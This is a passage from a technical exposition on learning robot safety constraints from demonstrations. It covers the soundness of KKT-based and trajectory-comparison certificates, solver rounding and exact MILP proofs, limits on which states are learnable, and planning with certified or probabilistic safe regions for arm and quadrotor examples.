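The learner can also make errors even with perfect demonstrations if the robot moves continuously, because the program checks the robot's path at only a finite number of instants. If a path with a lower objective value than the demonstration is unsafe only between those instants, the program has to label a safe state as unsafe.

For grids, Chou and colleagues bound how far from the true unsafe set such an error can lie, based on the largest distance between two points on a sampled stretch. The bound can be very loose. In an experiment with a simulated car, it was 8.2 units on a map about 8 units across. In that experiment, the learner certified some safe cells as unsafe because the sampled paths that crossed them were unsafe at other points.

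They state a similar result for parameterized constraints and add that the certified safe set remains correct. That isn't true in general when the unsafe set is a box. Suppose the true box spans 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. One demonstration goes from (0, 0) to (6, 0) around the top of the box, and another goes straight from (2.5, −2) to (2.5, 2). The learner samples the straight path from (0, 0) to (6, 0) only at its ends and its midpoint, (3, 0). The ends are safe, so it infers that (3, 0) is unsafe. Any axis-aligned box that contains (3, 0) but not (2.5, 0) lies entirely to the right of x = 2.5. The test therefore certifies (1.5, 0) as safe, although that point is the center of the true box.

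Recording more instants along the lower-cost path would prevent this error but make the program larger. If the list included (1.5, 0), the true box would satisfy the condition that at least one listed state is unsafe.

### Approximate KKT conditions

A known bound on excess cost is enough to correct the comparison with lower-cost trajectories, but no similar correction is known for the KKT conditions. Excess cost is only loosely related to the violation of these conditions, as two simple paths show.

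In the earlier example of a box that a robot could jump over, both demonstrations satisfied the KKT conditions exactly, but their costs were 11 percent higher than that of the best path. Suppose another robot crosses open ground in 100 steps of length 1, with the sum of squared step lengths as its cost. If a tremor shifts its waypoints by 0.01 to alternate sides of the straight line, the cost rises by 0.04 percent, but the stationarity violation is 0.08 at each waypoint and about 8 in total. A bound on the excess cost therefore doesn't determine how much violation the learner should allow.

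The learner must allow for some error in the demonstrations, because small errors can easily leave F empty. In the example with the box from 1 to 2 in x, suppose the demonstrator passes through (1, 1.05) instead of (1, 1), and then through (2, 1) as before. Stationarity holds at each waypoint only if the box touches it, so the exact conditions require the top of the box to be at both 1.05 and 1, which is impossible. A learner could instead keep every θ whose total violation is below some tolerance, and its certificates would be correct if θ* met that tolerance.

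Chou and colleagues report that the certified sets usually remain inner approximations in practice. In the bartender experiment, they recovered both true sets in full from five suboptimal human demonstrations. The older method, based on lower-cost trajectories, lost accuracy at some points in the same experiment because it had labeled some safe trajectories unsafe. These results are encouraging, but they come from a scene where the researchers already knew the true sets. A failed constraint qualification can also exclude θ*, even when a demonstration is optimal.

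### When a solver reports that no solution exists

The last way to lose θ* is through the solver. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) write in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* that virtually all available mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number to a fixed number of digits. These solvers accept violations of the conditions up to a small tolerance and cannot guarantee that accumulated rounding errors leave the result unaffected. A report of "infeasible" is therefore very reliable but not a proof.

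Solver tolerances are mostly safe because accepting slightly wrong values enlarges F. A very large M can enlarge F greatly. If M is ten million and the solver treats 0.999999 as equal to 1, a condition that should be fully in force has a slack of 10, which is the whole length of the track, so it no longer restricts anything. The learner then loses certificates, whereas an M that is too small can create false ones. Rounding is more dangerous when it makes the solver discard a part of F that contains valid solutions. The KKT conditions are particularly sensitive to this because they include equations, which a tiny error can make impossible to satisfy.

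Solvers don't accept strict inequalities such as g(k,θ) > 0, and a common substitute, g(k,θ) ≥ 0.001, can produce a false certificate. On the track, suppose a demonstration has visited 3, the end of the open unsafe interval, and the learner tests 3.0005, which is unsafe. No interval that starts at or after 3 contains this state by a margin of 0.001, so the test wrongly certifies it as safe. Writing g(k,θ) ≥ 0 instead avoids the error because it only adds candidates, but it loses some certificates at the edges. For example, the learner can no longer certify 4 as unsafe, even with direct evidence, because an interval that starts exactly at 4 now fits.

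### Exact solvers and checkable proofs

An exact solver computes with rational numbers and doesn't round. SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, is the first version of that open-source solver to offer exact solving for MILPs with rational input data. Hojny and colleagues describe a mode that uses no numerical tolerances and combines different levels of precision to save time. This mode can also record the steps of its proof so that a separate program can check them.

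The record uses the VIPR format, which *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced together with a checker and an extension of an earlier exact version of SCIP. The format is simple enough for researchers to write their own checkers without knowing how solvers work. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that formally proving all the solver's code correct is unrealistic because the code is too long and complicated. Checking a proof of each answer is more practical.

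A VIPR proof can only add up inequalities, split the problem into cases that cover every possibility, and round a bound when only whole numbers are involved. For example, if the sum of two whole numbers is at most 1.5, the bound can be rounded down to 1.

The certificate that 0.5 is safe on the original track needs only the first two kinds of step. If 0.5 were unsafe, the start a of the interval would be at most 0.5. The evidence that 6 is unsafe gives b ≥ 6. The visit to 2 gives a binary variable z and two conditions, a ≥ 2 − 10(1 − z) and b ≤ 2 + 10z. The proof splits on z:

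- if z = 1, then a ≥ 2, which together with a ≤ 0.5 gives 2 ≤ 0.5;
- if z = 0, then b ≤ 2, which together with b ≥ 6 gives 6 ≤ 2.

Both cases are impossible, and z can take no other value. A checker only has to confirm the additions and the case split, however long the solver took to find them.

The checker can also have faults. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) presents two invalid certificates that the reference checker, viprchk, handled wrongly. One contained a step with no justification, yet viprchk reported it as valid. The other was for a problem with no solution and listed none, yet viprchk printed a message that it had successfully checked a solution. These certificates were built deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary solver output contains such errors, but they are a good reason to use a second, independent checker.

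Exact arithmetic also doesn't correct errors in the program's inputs. The position of the bartender's hand depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles, which the computer rounds before the solver starts. If two recorded states touch the same face of a box and their coordinates differ in the last digit, an exact solver will find that no face passes through both. The engineer therefore has to replace the KKT equations with narrow bands wide enough to cover rounding and measurement error. This replacement enlarges F, so it can't create a false certificate by itself.

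### What an engineer can check

Besides confirming that F isn't empty, an engineer can hold back one demonstration, compute certificates from the others, and see whether the held-back demonstration enters a state certified as unsafe. If it does, one of the assumptions is wrong. This check can't reveal unsafe states certified as safe, because no demonstration enters an unsafe state.

The engineer can look for those more dangerous errors by planning a path for the held-back task that uses only states certified as safe and does better on the task's objective than the demonstration. If such a path exists, either the demonstration isn't optimal or some certificate is false. On the track with the second unsafe interval, this conflict might appear if a demonstrator took a worse path to avoid landing at 0.6. The check finds nothing if landing there wouldn't improve the path in any task.

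It also helps to know which facts a certificate depends on. When a program has no solution, a tool in SCIP 10.0 can find a small group of conflicting conditions in which removing any one resolves the conflict. For example, the certificate that 5 is unsafe depends only on the evidence about 4 and 6. If both came from the same hurried demonstration, an engineer may want another demonstration before relying on the result. Repeating the test with one more box than the data require shows which certificates depend on the assumed number of boxes.

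The engineer can calculate a large enough M for positions from the recorded data and the allowed range of θ. No similar calculation bounds the KKT multipliers in general, so their limits remain an assumption. The engineer must also assume that every demonstrated state was safe, that the cost function or its allowed range is right, and that the demonstrations are as close to optimal as the method requires. The hardest assumption to test is the form of the constraint, because an obstacle that never influenced a demonstration can't be detected from the data. Someone who knows the workplace has to say how many such obstacles there could be.

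## Which states can be certified at all

Even when every assumption holds and the test is sound, meaning that all its certificates are true, it may certify very little. Its completeness, or how much of the true safe and unsafe sets it certifies, is limited by which states are learnable. A state is learnable if some set of demonstrations, possibly infinite, would lead the test to certify it. Any other state stays undecided however many demonstrations the robot receives.

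Chou and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that every safe state is learnable because some optimal demonstration passes through it, most simply one for a task that starts there. This assumes someone can set such a task. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has not yet crashed, but a safe demonstration can include that state only if the recording ends before the crash.

For many unsafe states, by contrast, no task provides enough evidence.

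### The outer shell of the unsafe set

In 2018, Chou and colleagues proved a limit for a learner that assumes nothing about the shape of the unsafe set. Their theorem concerns constraints on the robot's state x. It uses the signed distance sd(x, A), which is the distance from x to the boundary of the unsafe set A, with a minus sign if x is inside A. If the robot moves in discrete steps with ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ ≤ Δx for all t, then

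learnable unsafe states ⊆ {x ∈ A : −Δx ≤ sd(x, A) ≤ 0}.

The set on the right is a shell just inside the boundary, as thick as the robot's longest step. If the unsafe set is a disc of radius 5 and the robot moves at most 1 per step, the shell is the ring between radius 4 and radius 5. This ring covers 36 percent of the disc, and the test can never certify the other 64 percent.

As on a grid, a state can be certified unsafe only if a lower-cost trajectory passes through it and all the other states on that trajectory are known to be safe. The state just before it on the trajectory is therefore safe and at most Δx away, so the boundary of the unsafe set is also at most Δx away.

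A shorter time step makes the shell thinner. Halving the longest step in the example reduces the shell to 19 percent of the disc. In continuous time, the learnable unsafe states all lie on the boundary, provided the state can't jump. A continuous path into the unsafe set passes through infinitely many unsafe states, and the learner can't single out any one of them as unsafe. If states on the boundary count as safe, as they do when g(k,θ) = 0 means safe, no unsafe state can be certified. A learner that samples the path at a few instants can certify deeper states but may produce the false certificates described earlier.

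### States in the shell that stay undecided

The theorem gives only an upper limit on which states can be certified as unsafe. Suppose a robot hops along the one-dimensional track, where the unsafe interval runs from 3 to 7, and its cost is the sum of the squared hop lengths. If no hop may be longer than 3, the shell contains the whole interval, since every point is within 2 of an end. But the robot can't cross the interval, which is 4 long, so every task stays on one side. For such a task, a row of equal hops has the lowest cost of any path with the same number of hops, so the test never certifies any state as unsafe.

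If hops may be as long as 4, one demonstration is enough to certify the whole unsafe interval. To get from 2 to 8 in three hops, the robot has to land at 3 and 7. Landing anywhere between 3 and 6 instead of at 3 would have given a lower objective value, and so would landing anywhere between 4 and 7 instead of at 7. The learner can therefore certify every point between 3 and 7 as unsafe without assuming that the unsafe set is an interval.

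The cost function can also prevent parts of the shell from being certified. With squared step lengths, the cost is lowest when a waypoint is halfway between its neighbours. Next to a long straight edge, both neighbours are on the safe side, so the halfway point is also safe and no lower-cost detour enters the unsafe set. Chou and colleagues saw this in their grid experiment with the U-shaped region, where cells near long straight edges could not be certified.

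A robot in an empty rectangular room is an extreme case. If the robot minimizes this cost, it always goes straight from start to goal, so a learner can't locate the walls from its demonstrations, even if the learner knows the room is rectangular. The two cells that stayed undecided in the 5 × 5 grid are also in the shell.

Restrictive dynamics further limit which states can be certified. Another theorem in the 2018 paper applies to a stretch of a demonstration whose two end states stay fixed. The learner can obtain a lower-cost trajectory from this stretch only if the dynamics and control limits allow at least one state in between to move. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. It is not met, for example, when a robot must cover a distance of 3 in three steps of length at most 1, because only one path does that.

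A vehicle with momentum illustrates a milder form of the problem. Suppose it moves along a line with constant acceleration during each time step, and its position and velocity are fixed at both ends of a stretch of its trajectory. Over two steps, the required final position and velocity determine both accelerations. Over three steps, one degree of freedom remains, but using it shifts both intermediate positions by the same amount. The learner can't move one without the other, so it learns only that one of the two new positions is unsafe. To tell which one, it needs a demonstration that proves the other safe.

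### What an assumed shape adds

A parameterization lets the learner certify states beyond the shell, as in the earlier single-interval examples. In their 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues said this kind of extrapolation makes it possible to learn high-dimensional constraints.

It has a limit of its own, which Chou and colleagues proved in their journal article. Write A_Δx for the shell, and let F_Δx contain every θ that makes all the demonstrated states safe and all of A_Δx unsafe. Then

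certified unsafe set ⊆ learnable unsafe states ⊆ ⋂ {x : g(x,θ) > 0}, over all θ in F_Δx.

The learner can never certify more unsafe states than it could if it knew that the entire shell was unsafe. A robot can't reach the deeper part of the unsafe set without first landing in the shell, so every unsafe trajectory with a safe start and goal has a state in the shell. Any θ that makes the whole shell unsafe is therefore consistent with all these trajectories. This means F_Δx is a subset of F, and by the monotonicity lemma it certifies at least as much. In continuous time, the boundary replaces the shell.

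This limit depends on the assumed shape of the unsafe set. Suppose the true unsafe set is a large square. If the learner allows at most three boxes, any boxes that cover the shell also cover the middle, so the limit is the whole square. If it allows four, the boxes can form a frame around a safe middle, so the limit shrinks to the shell and no demonstration can prove the middle unsafe.

### Local against global optimality

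The 2020 method may certify fewer states because it makes a weaker assumption, that demonstrations are only locally optimal. Let F_glo be the set of consistent parameters when the learner knows that the demonstrations are globally optimal and has every trajectory with a lower objective value. Let F_loc be the set of parameters consistent with the KKT conditions for the same demonstrations.

1. Take any θ in F_glo. Under this θ, the demonstrations are safe and every cheaper trajectory is unsafe, so each demonstration is globally optimal.
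2. A globally optimal demonstration is also locally optimal, so it satisfies the KKT conditions under θ, given the regularity condition discussed earlier.
3. Hence θ is in F_loc, and F_glo is part of F_loc.
4. By the monotonicity lemma, every state that F_loc certifies as unsafe, F_glo certifies as unsafe too.

Chou and colleagues state a broader theorem, that every unsafe state learnable from locally optimal demonstrations is also learnable from globally optimal ones. Their proof covers only the case above, in which both tests use the same demonstrations, but their definition of local learnability also allows demonstrations that are not globally optimal. These can provide extra information if the available tasks are limited.

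For example, suppose every task starts and ends on the floor, at height 0, and a box hangs from height 0.25 to height 0.75. The learner knows the box's size but not how high it hangs. The globally optimal path always runs along the floor, so the learner can't infer anything about the box from it. If someone doesn't notice that the floor is free and instead climbs over the box, landing on its top, the demonstration is locally optimal. The KKT conditions then fix the height of the top, and the learner can certify the whole box as unsafe. The broader theorem therefore needs a condition on which tasks are available.

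A small example in the 2020 paper shows that less can usually be certified when demonstrations are assumed to be only locally optimal. Two demonstrations show a robot in the plane going around an obstacle, which the learner assumes is an axis-aligned box. If the learner assumes global optimality, sampled lower-cost trajectories prove that several states are unsafe. Because the obstacle is a box, the region between those states must also be unsafe. If the learner assumes only local optimality, both demonstrations are consistent with an obstacle that is a horizontal line of zero thickness. The line touches the middle state of each demonstration, so no small change can lower the cost. Chou and colleagues report that no region of any size can then be certified as safe or unsafe.

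Two separate lines could explain another pair of demonstrations, but a single box can't be two lines, so the learner recovers the safe and unsafe sets exactly.

### Why the order can reverse

The proof requires every cheaper trajectory. A real learner has only a sample, and then the KKT conditions may certify more.

The three-step task from (0, 0) to (3, 0) shows both outcomes. If the true unsafe box runs from 0.2 to 2.8 in x and from −1 to 1 in y, it is too wide to jump over, so the demonstration through (1, 1) and (2, 1) and the one through (1, −1) and (2, −1) are both globally optimal. As before, the KKT conditions certify as unsafe only the states with x between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 1. Comparison with every trajectory that has a lower objective value certifies at least the states with x between 0.5 and 2.5 over the same range of y, which is twice the area.

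Suppose the learner has sampled only one lower-cost trajectory for each demonstration. One passes through (1, 0.3) and (2, 0.3), and the other through (1, −0.3) and (2, −0.3). A narrow box around x = 1 explains both, and so does a narrow box around x = 2. The two boxes don't overlap, so the sampled trajectories don't certify any unsafe state.

Chou and colleagues found the same reversal in their robot experiments. For the bartender, they represented the arm's volume by 18 points, which all had to stay clear of the furniture and the customer. This multiplied the number of unknowns in the older method's program by 18 and limited how many sampled trajectories the solver could handle. The older method learned the permitted tilt of the glass fairly well, but unlike the KKT method, it didn't learn that the bar top and the cabinet are unsafe.

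The quadrotor experiment is a cleaner comparison because an optimizer generated all six demonstrations, rather than a person. The learner had to find 23 numbers that describe two buildings and the limits on the quadrotor's orientation, angular velocity and controls. The older method was given the exact cost, while the KKT method was given only a range of costs. The two did about equally well on some of the simpler limits, such as the safe range of angular velocities, but the older method did worse on the buildings and the unsafe sets.

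According to Chou and colleagues, the quadrotor's momentum makes it hard to find trajectories with a lower objective value that show a particular state to be unsafe. They add that a trajectory with a lower value may have broken any of several unknown limits, and the solver could change which limit it treated as broken when new data arrived.

### Uncertainty about the cost

When the learner doesn't know the cost exactly, F can only grow, so the learner can't certify more than it could with a known cost. How much it loses depends on which costs it considers possible. Chou and colleagues tested two families of cost functions on the pair of demonstrations that had revealed the box exactly:

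- The smaller family has two unknown weights, one on the squared horizontal part of each step and one on the squared vertical part. Each weight can be anywhere from −5 to 5.
- The larger family has 20 unknown weights, on the even powers from 2 to 20 of the horizontal and vertical parts. Each weight can be anywhere from 0.001 to 5.

With two weights, the learner could certify only the states the robot had visited. If both weights are −1, the demonstrator wants the longest path rather than the shortest, and the recorded paths are locally optimal for that goal even if there are no obstacles. The learner would have the same problem if the range of weights reached only down to zero, for the reason given earlier.

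With 20 weights, the learner still recovered the safe and unsafe sets exactly. In the three-step task, slightly lowering the first waypoint reduces every even power of the path's rise, so the top of the box must be at the waypoint's height for any positive weights, as it was with one unknown weight.

The number of unknown weights therefore matters much less than the range of behaviour they can explain. An engineer can test a proposed family of costs by removing the unknown constraint from the program and checking whether any cost in the family still explains the demonstrations. If one does, and the assumed form permits an empty unsafe set, no state can be certified as unsafe.

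### Which demonstrations are informative

A demonstration gives information about the unsafe set only if the constraint changed the path. A robot that hops from 0 to 2 on the track takes the same path under every interval in F, so recording it adds nothing. The task from 2 to 8 with hops of at most 4 is much more informative. Each interval in F that the robot can cross would make it land at that interval's two ends, so the recording identifies the true interval.

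The KKT method also benefits from demonstrations that touch opposite sides of an obstacle, because demonstrations on only one side may be consistent with an obstacle that is a line of zero thickness. Even uninformative demonstrations enlarge the KKT program, which Chou and colleagues gave as a reason to develop a way of choosing demonstrations.

The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses tasks in this way. Doing so can't make a certificate false, because the soundness proof doesn't require the tasks to be random.

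No choice of start and goal will reveal the walls of the rectangular room, but a different cost might. In 2018, Chou and colleagues suggested studying which cost functions reveal more about a constraint. For instance, if someone asked the demonstrator to keep as far to the right as possible on the way to the goal, the path would run along the right-hand wall.

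## Planning with certified safe and unsafe regions

When the bartender has to serve a customer on a new stool, its motion planner searches for a path by proposing thousands of arm positions and discarding those that might break a constraint. A geometric collision checker can check the positions against known obstacles. In 2020, Chou and colleagues described two ways to check them against a learned constraint.

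The explicit method runs volume extraction repeatedly before planning and stores the certified boxes. The planner then only checks whether a state lies in one of them, which takes a few comparisons. The implicit method stores no regions and runs the feasibility test on each state the planner proposes.

Explicit regions take more computation at the start than the implicit test, but almost none later. At the bartender's average of 12.1 seconds per box, extracting 1,000 boxes takes about 3.4 hours, but the robot can reuse them for every later task. The implicit test needs no boxes, so it also works for curved boundaries and in corners that the stored boxes miss. An engineer can combine the two by planning inside the boxes and calling the solver only for states outside them.

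The planner can also postpone the tests by planning with a single fitted θ and then testing only the states on the finished path. At 16.4 seconds per test, testing a path of 30 states takes about eight minutes. If a state fails, the solver has found a θ in F under which that state is unsafe, and the next plan must also be safe under this θ. The planner may need many rounds of planning and testing.

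### Proved safe and not proved unsafe

A plan is proved safe if every constraint state on it is certified safe. The robot can then carry out the plan without violating the constraint at those states, even if it doesn't know which θ in F is the true one.

If the certified safe set is too small to contain a whole plan, the planner can look for one that only avoids the certified unsafe set. Such a plan is worth considering, but its undecided states may turn out to be unsafe, so it isn't safe enough for a task like moving a glass past a customer's face.

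The certified unsafe set is more useful for refusing a task. If every path to the goal passes through it, the planner can report that no safe path exists, and further demonstrations will not change that result.

Checking states one at a time can miss plans that are certain to fail. In an earlier example, a sampled trajectory proved that (1, 0.3) or (2, 0.3) is unsafe, but the data didn't determine which. A new plan that lands on both points must break the constraint, although neither point is in the certified unsafe set. The learner can detect this by solving a single program that looks for a θ in F under which every state in the plan is safe. If there is no such θ, the plan is proved unsafe. Safe plans can still be certified one state at a time, because if each state is safe under every θ in F, all of them are safe together.

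### The 2020 arm and quadrotor experiments

Chou and colleagues planned new motions for three simulated robots. They measured all times on a laptop and averaged the times per test and per box over ten queries.

| | Bartender arm | Arm near glassware | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5, by people | 2 | 6, by an optimizer |
| Unknown constraint | 15 numbers | an ellipse | 23 numbers |
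| Time to find a θ that fits | 17.2 s | not possible | 19.4 s |
| Test of one state | 16.4 s | 0.073 s | 26.6 s |
| Extraction of one box | 12.1 s | not possible | 43.0 s |
| Use in the planner | explicit | implicit | explicit |

In the bartender example, CBiRRT, a planner for arms whose hand must keep to certain poses, used the certified boxes to find new paths to the customer. These paths have no guarantee because the human demonstrations were suboptimal. Representing the arm's body with 18 points is another weakness, since a narrow object could fit between two of them. Padding the obstacles by the largest distance from any part of the arm to its nearest sample point would fix this second problem.

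In the glassware experiment, an arm moved a heavy object while its hand had to stay outside an elliptical region about 0.9 by 0.45 units across. The relaxed KKT conditions for this constraint only allow testing one state at a time, so the researchers used the feasibility test in place of the collision checker in STOMP, a planner that improves a path by trying random variations of it.

Two plans took 2 and 6 minutes, enough time for at most about 1,600 and 4,900 tests at 0.073 seconds each. With the bartender's program, 1,600 tests would have taken more than seven hours, so implicit planning is practical only when the program is small. Chou and colleagues point out that starting the solver from the previous query's solution could save time, since STOMP tends to generate states close to earlier ones.

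The quadrotor experiment, whose demonstrations came from an optimizer, comes closest to satisfying the theorem's assumptions. The researchers passed the certified regions to a trajectory optimizer, which found new flight paths around the two buildings.

### Motion between time steps

The planners in these experiments check the learned constraint at discrete time steps, but a real robot moves continuously. On the track, the plan 1, 2, 8, 9 uses only states that demonstrations have visited, so each is certified safe. A robot that hops can carry out this plan, but one that rolls has to pass through everything from 4 to 6, which is certified unsafe. Smaller time steps make such errors less likely, but a thin enough obstacle can still fit between two consecutive checked states.

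If the robot moves in a straight line in the constraint space, the planner can require each pair of consecutive states to lie in the same certified box. A box is convex, so it also contains the line between them. The planner would reject the step from 2 to 8, because no certified box contains both.

A hand usually moves along a curve when the arm's joints turn, so the planner needs a margin instead. If no coordinate of the constraint state can change faster than v, and the time between steps is Δt, then each coordinate always stays within vΔt/2 of its value at the nearer step. The whole motion is therefore safe if the box extending slightly more than vΔt/2 in each direction around every planned state is certified safe. For a hand that moves at most 0.5 metres per second, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the margin is 2.5 centimetres.

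For straight motions, the solver can also test a whole segment at once. Write the state between k₁ and k₂ as

k = k₁ + s(k₂ − k₁), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1,

and ask whether any s and any θ in F make k unsafe. Volume extraction already treats the state as an unknown, and s adds no product of unknowns when the constraint is a box, so the program is still a MILP. Between 1 and 2 it is infeasible, which certifies the whole segment. Between 2 and 8 it has solutions, for example s = 0.5 with a = 3 and b = 7, so the segment isn't certified.

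### Tracking error and an inexact model

Robots also stray from their plans because motors lag, wind pushes them, and the equations of motion omit some effects. If a plan stops at 2 on the track and the robot overshoots by 0.1, it ends up at 2.1, which is undecided.

Given a bound on the tracking error, a planner can use volume extraction to check whether a planned state leaves enough room for that error. Volume extraction certifies every box around the state 1 with a half-width below 1, so a plan that stops there tolerates any error below 1. A plan that stops at 2 tolerates no overshoot. For continuous motion, the room must cover the tracking error plus the margin vΔt/2.

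The bound is hard to compute because an error at one step affects all the later ones. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) compute it for a given plan and controller in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. The controller is a neural network with at most about 100 neurons that steers the robot back towards the plan. For each time step, their software calculates a box that contains every state the robot could reach from any allowed start, under any disturbance up to a stated size. If all the boxes lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the goal region, the robot is safe at every time step and reaches the goal.

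The boxes are outer approximations, larger than the sets of states the robot can really reach. Nath and colleagues take the safe set as given, but a certified safe set can replace it, because the inclusions then form a chain:

reachable states ⊆ computed box ⊆ certified safe set ⊆ true safe set.

The tests used plans from generative models, neural networks that produce many different trajectories for the same task. For a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, 78.5 percent of 126 plans were safe when executed without feedback, and 94.4 percent were safe with the tracking controller. The method keeps only plans that pass the check, so every plan it used was certified from the same set of starting states.

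Tracking helps little if the plans are bad. In another simulation, a model that turns an image and a written instruction into waypoints produced plans that were safe in only 16 percent of 50 trials, even with the controller. The check again let the researchers discard the unsafe plans. A physical wheeled robot stayed within the computed boxes.

Random simulation is a poor substitute for the check. In one scenario, Nath and colleagues found only seven collisions in a million simulated runs, but the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle. Because the boxes are too large, such an overlap doesn't prove a collision is possible, but it stops the planner from treating the plan as safe.

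The calculation is slow. It averaged about two minutes for the planar quadcopter and took 36 minutes for one with a 12-dimensional state, for a flight of 5 seconds, so it is better suited to certifying a library of motions in advance than to replanning during a task. Its result also depends on the stated bound on disturbances and holds only at the time steps, so the margin for motion between them is still necessary.

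### States from which failure is unavoidable

A car is driving straight at a wall at 10 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. When the car is 8 metres from the wall, its position satisfies the constraint and can be correctly certified as safe, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

The backward reachable tube of an unsafe set contains the set itself and every other state from which nothing the robot does can guarantee that it stays out of the set. Qadri and colleagues also allow for disturbances such as wind and assume the worst one.

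A robot never enters the tube if it exactly follows a complete plan that is certified both at and between time steps and ends with the robot at rest, because from every point along the plan, the remainder is a safe way to continue. The robot can enter the tube if a plan ends while it is still moving, or if it plans only a short distance ahead and expects to find the next stretch later. The planner can prevent this by requiring every plan to end at rest in a certified state, or by keeping a certified braking manoeuvre ready at each step.

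Alternatively, an engineer can treat the whole region outside the certified safe set as unsafe and compute that region's tube for the robot's own dynamics. The region contains the true unsafe set, so its tube contains the true tube, and a robot that stays outside the larger tube can always remain safe. Such calculations require a lot of computation in many dimensions. For a car described by two position coordinates and a heading, Qadri and colleagues used a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points, or eight million.

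#### Learners that recover the tube

Qadri and colleagues argue that some constraint learners recover the tube. A policy that never enters the unsafe set can't enter the tube either, because from inside the tube there is no guarantee that it can avoid the unsafe set. The best policy that avoids the unsafe set is therefore also the best policy that avoids the tube, so the same demonstrations fit both constraints.

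Qadri and colleagues then consider a learner that compares how often an unconstrained policy and the expert visit each state. A state's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the unconstrained policy's visit frequency to the expert's. The score is infinite only for states that the unconstrained policy visits and the expert never does. If both policies randomize enough to visit every state they can, those states are exactly the tube. The theorem also requires a perfect classifier. Demonstrations of many tasks make the coverage assumption easier to meet, but a real data set will still have gaps.

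The experiments tested Kim and colleagues' algorithm on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle. The agile car could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and the other by up to 0.7. With about 200 demonstrations for each car, the learned sets resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the expert rarely visited. For a very agile robot, the tube is almost the same as the unsafe set. The researchers suggest this is why earlier work, which often used such robots, gave the impression that learners recover the unsafe set itself.

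Transfer to another robot depends on which robot gave the demonstrations:

- From a very agile robot to a less agile one, the learned set is close to the true unsafe set, so the new robot can plan with it without unnecessary detours.
- From a less agile robot to a more agile one, the learned set is too large, and the new robot avoids states from which it could easily escape.
- From a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one, the result is also too cautious. The sluggish robot has to stay out of the other robot's tube, and therefore out of every state from which it can't be sure of doing so.

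In all three cases, the new robot must plan with its own dynamics to stay out of the learned set at all times. Checking only that its current state is outside the set isn't enough. For example, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second per second needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. At that speed and 11 metres from the wall, it is outside the first car's tube but already inside its own. As future work, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several robots and intersecting the results, which should approximate the unsafe set the robots share.

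The feasibility test, by contrast, doesn't choose one explanation. Suppose the assumed form can describe limits on position and speed together, and the evidence comes from completed demonstrations and lower-cost trajectories. Both the wall and its tube can then fit the data, since every trajectory that hits the wall also enters the tube. States in the tube but outside the wall stay undecided. If the form describes only positions, the tube usually isn't a candidate. A position certificate then remains valid for a robot with different brakes if the same constraint applies to it, but the planner has to keep the speed low enough for those brakes.

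### Planning with a belief over constraints

A small set of demonstrations will not touch every obstacle in a cluttered home, so there may be no fully certified path to the goal. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, let the robot enter undecided states but require it to consider how many of the constraints in F each plan would violate.

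The method first computes all of F. When the constraints are made of boxes, F is a finite union of boxes in the space of θ. The solver finds the largest box in which every θ fits the demonstrations, removes it and repeats until nothing is left. To make a condition hold throughout a box, the program describes the box's range in each parameter by a centre c and a half-width w. For example, the condition a ≥ 2 becomes c − w ≥ 2. On the track, the solver finds the whole square in one round, with centre (3, 7) and both half-widths equal to 1. For constraints made of boxes, the procedure provably ends after finitely many rounds and covers all of F.

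The method then defines a belief, which is a probability distribution over θ. It starts from a prior, which is uniform in the experiments, sets it to zero outside F and rescales the rest. With a uniform prior, the probability that a plan is safe is the share of F for which every state on the plan is safe. Suppose a hopping robot has to land at 2.5 and then at 7.5. The plan is safe if a ≥ 2.5 and b ≤ 7.5. This holds in a square of area 2.25 within F, which has area 4, so the probability is about 56 percent.

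To find a plan that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, the solver chooses the trajectory together with several boxes in F. The boxes may not overlap, the trajectory must be safe for every θ in each of them, and their combined volume must be at least 1 − ε times that of F. Chou and colleagues prove that any solution meets the required probability. A plan with lower cost may exist, because a few boxes may not cover every θ for which a trajectory is safe. The solver can also maximize the probability of safety, or minimize the ratio of cost to that probability.

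The robot updates the belief as it moves. If it lands at 2.5 and its sensors detect no violation, a must be at least 2.5, and the probability that 7.5 is safe is now 75 percent. If they detect a violation, a must be below 2.5, and the robot needs a new plan. The planner can prepare such plans in advance because, if the assumed form is right, unexpected results can occur only at undecided states.

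This guarantee is much weaker than a certificate. It depends on the prior, and Chou and colleagues found that a prior favouring larger obstacles gives more cautious paths. The probability also refers to constraints drawn at random from the belief, whereas a robot in one workplace faces one fixed constraint, so a plan that violates it will fail every time it is repeated. For some nonlinear problems, they plan with a finite sample of constraints instead of all of F, and those plans lack even the probabilistic guarantee.

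#### A payload, a shelf and a maze

In the first experiment, a quadrotor carried a payload of uncertain weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. One demonstration did not determine how far the obstacle extended in one direction. It showed that a squared control input of 97.85 was safe, but not whether values between 97.85 and 100 were. No plan could satisfy every constraint in F within the 30 time steps allowed. The safest plan climbed over every possible obstacle but risked exceeding the control limit, and it was safe for 69.1 percent of F.

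The researchers then drew true constraints at random from F and counted violations on the way to the goal. Their method averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that satisfied as many sampled constraints as it could averaged 1.30, and one that avoided little more than the certified unsafe set averaged 9.10. Knowing that a state is "not definitely unsafe" therefore gives little protection when F is large.

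The shares of F covered by the first plan and its four contingencies imply an average of about 0.52 violations, and the full predicted distribution of violations closely matched the results of 500,000 simulated trials. Because the trials used constraints sampled from the same belief, they confirm the calculation but don't test whether the belief is accurate.

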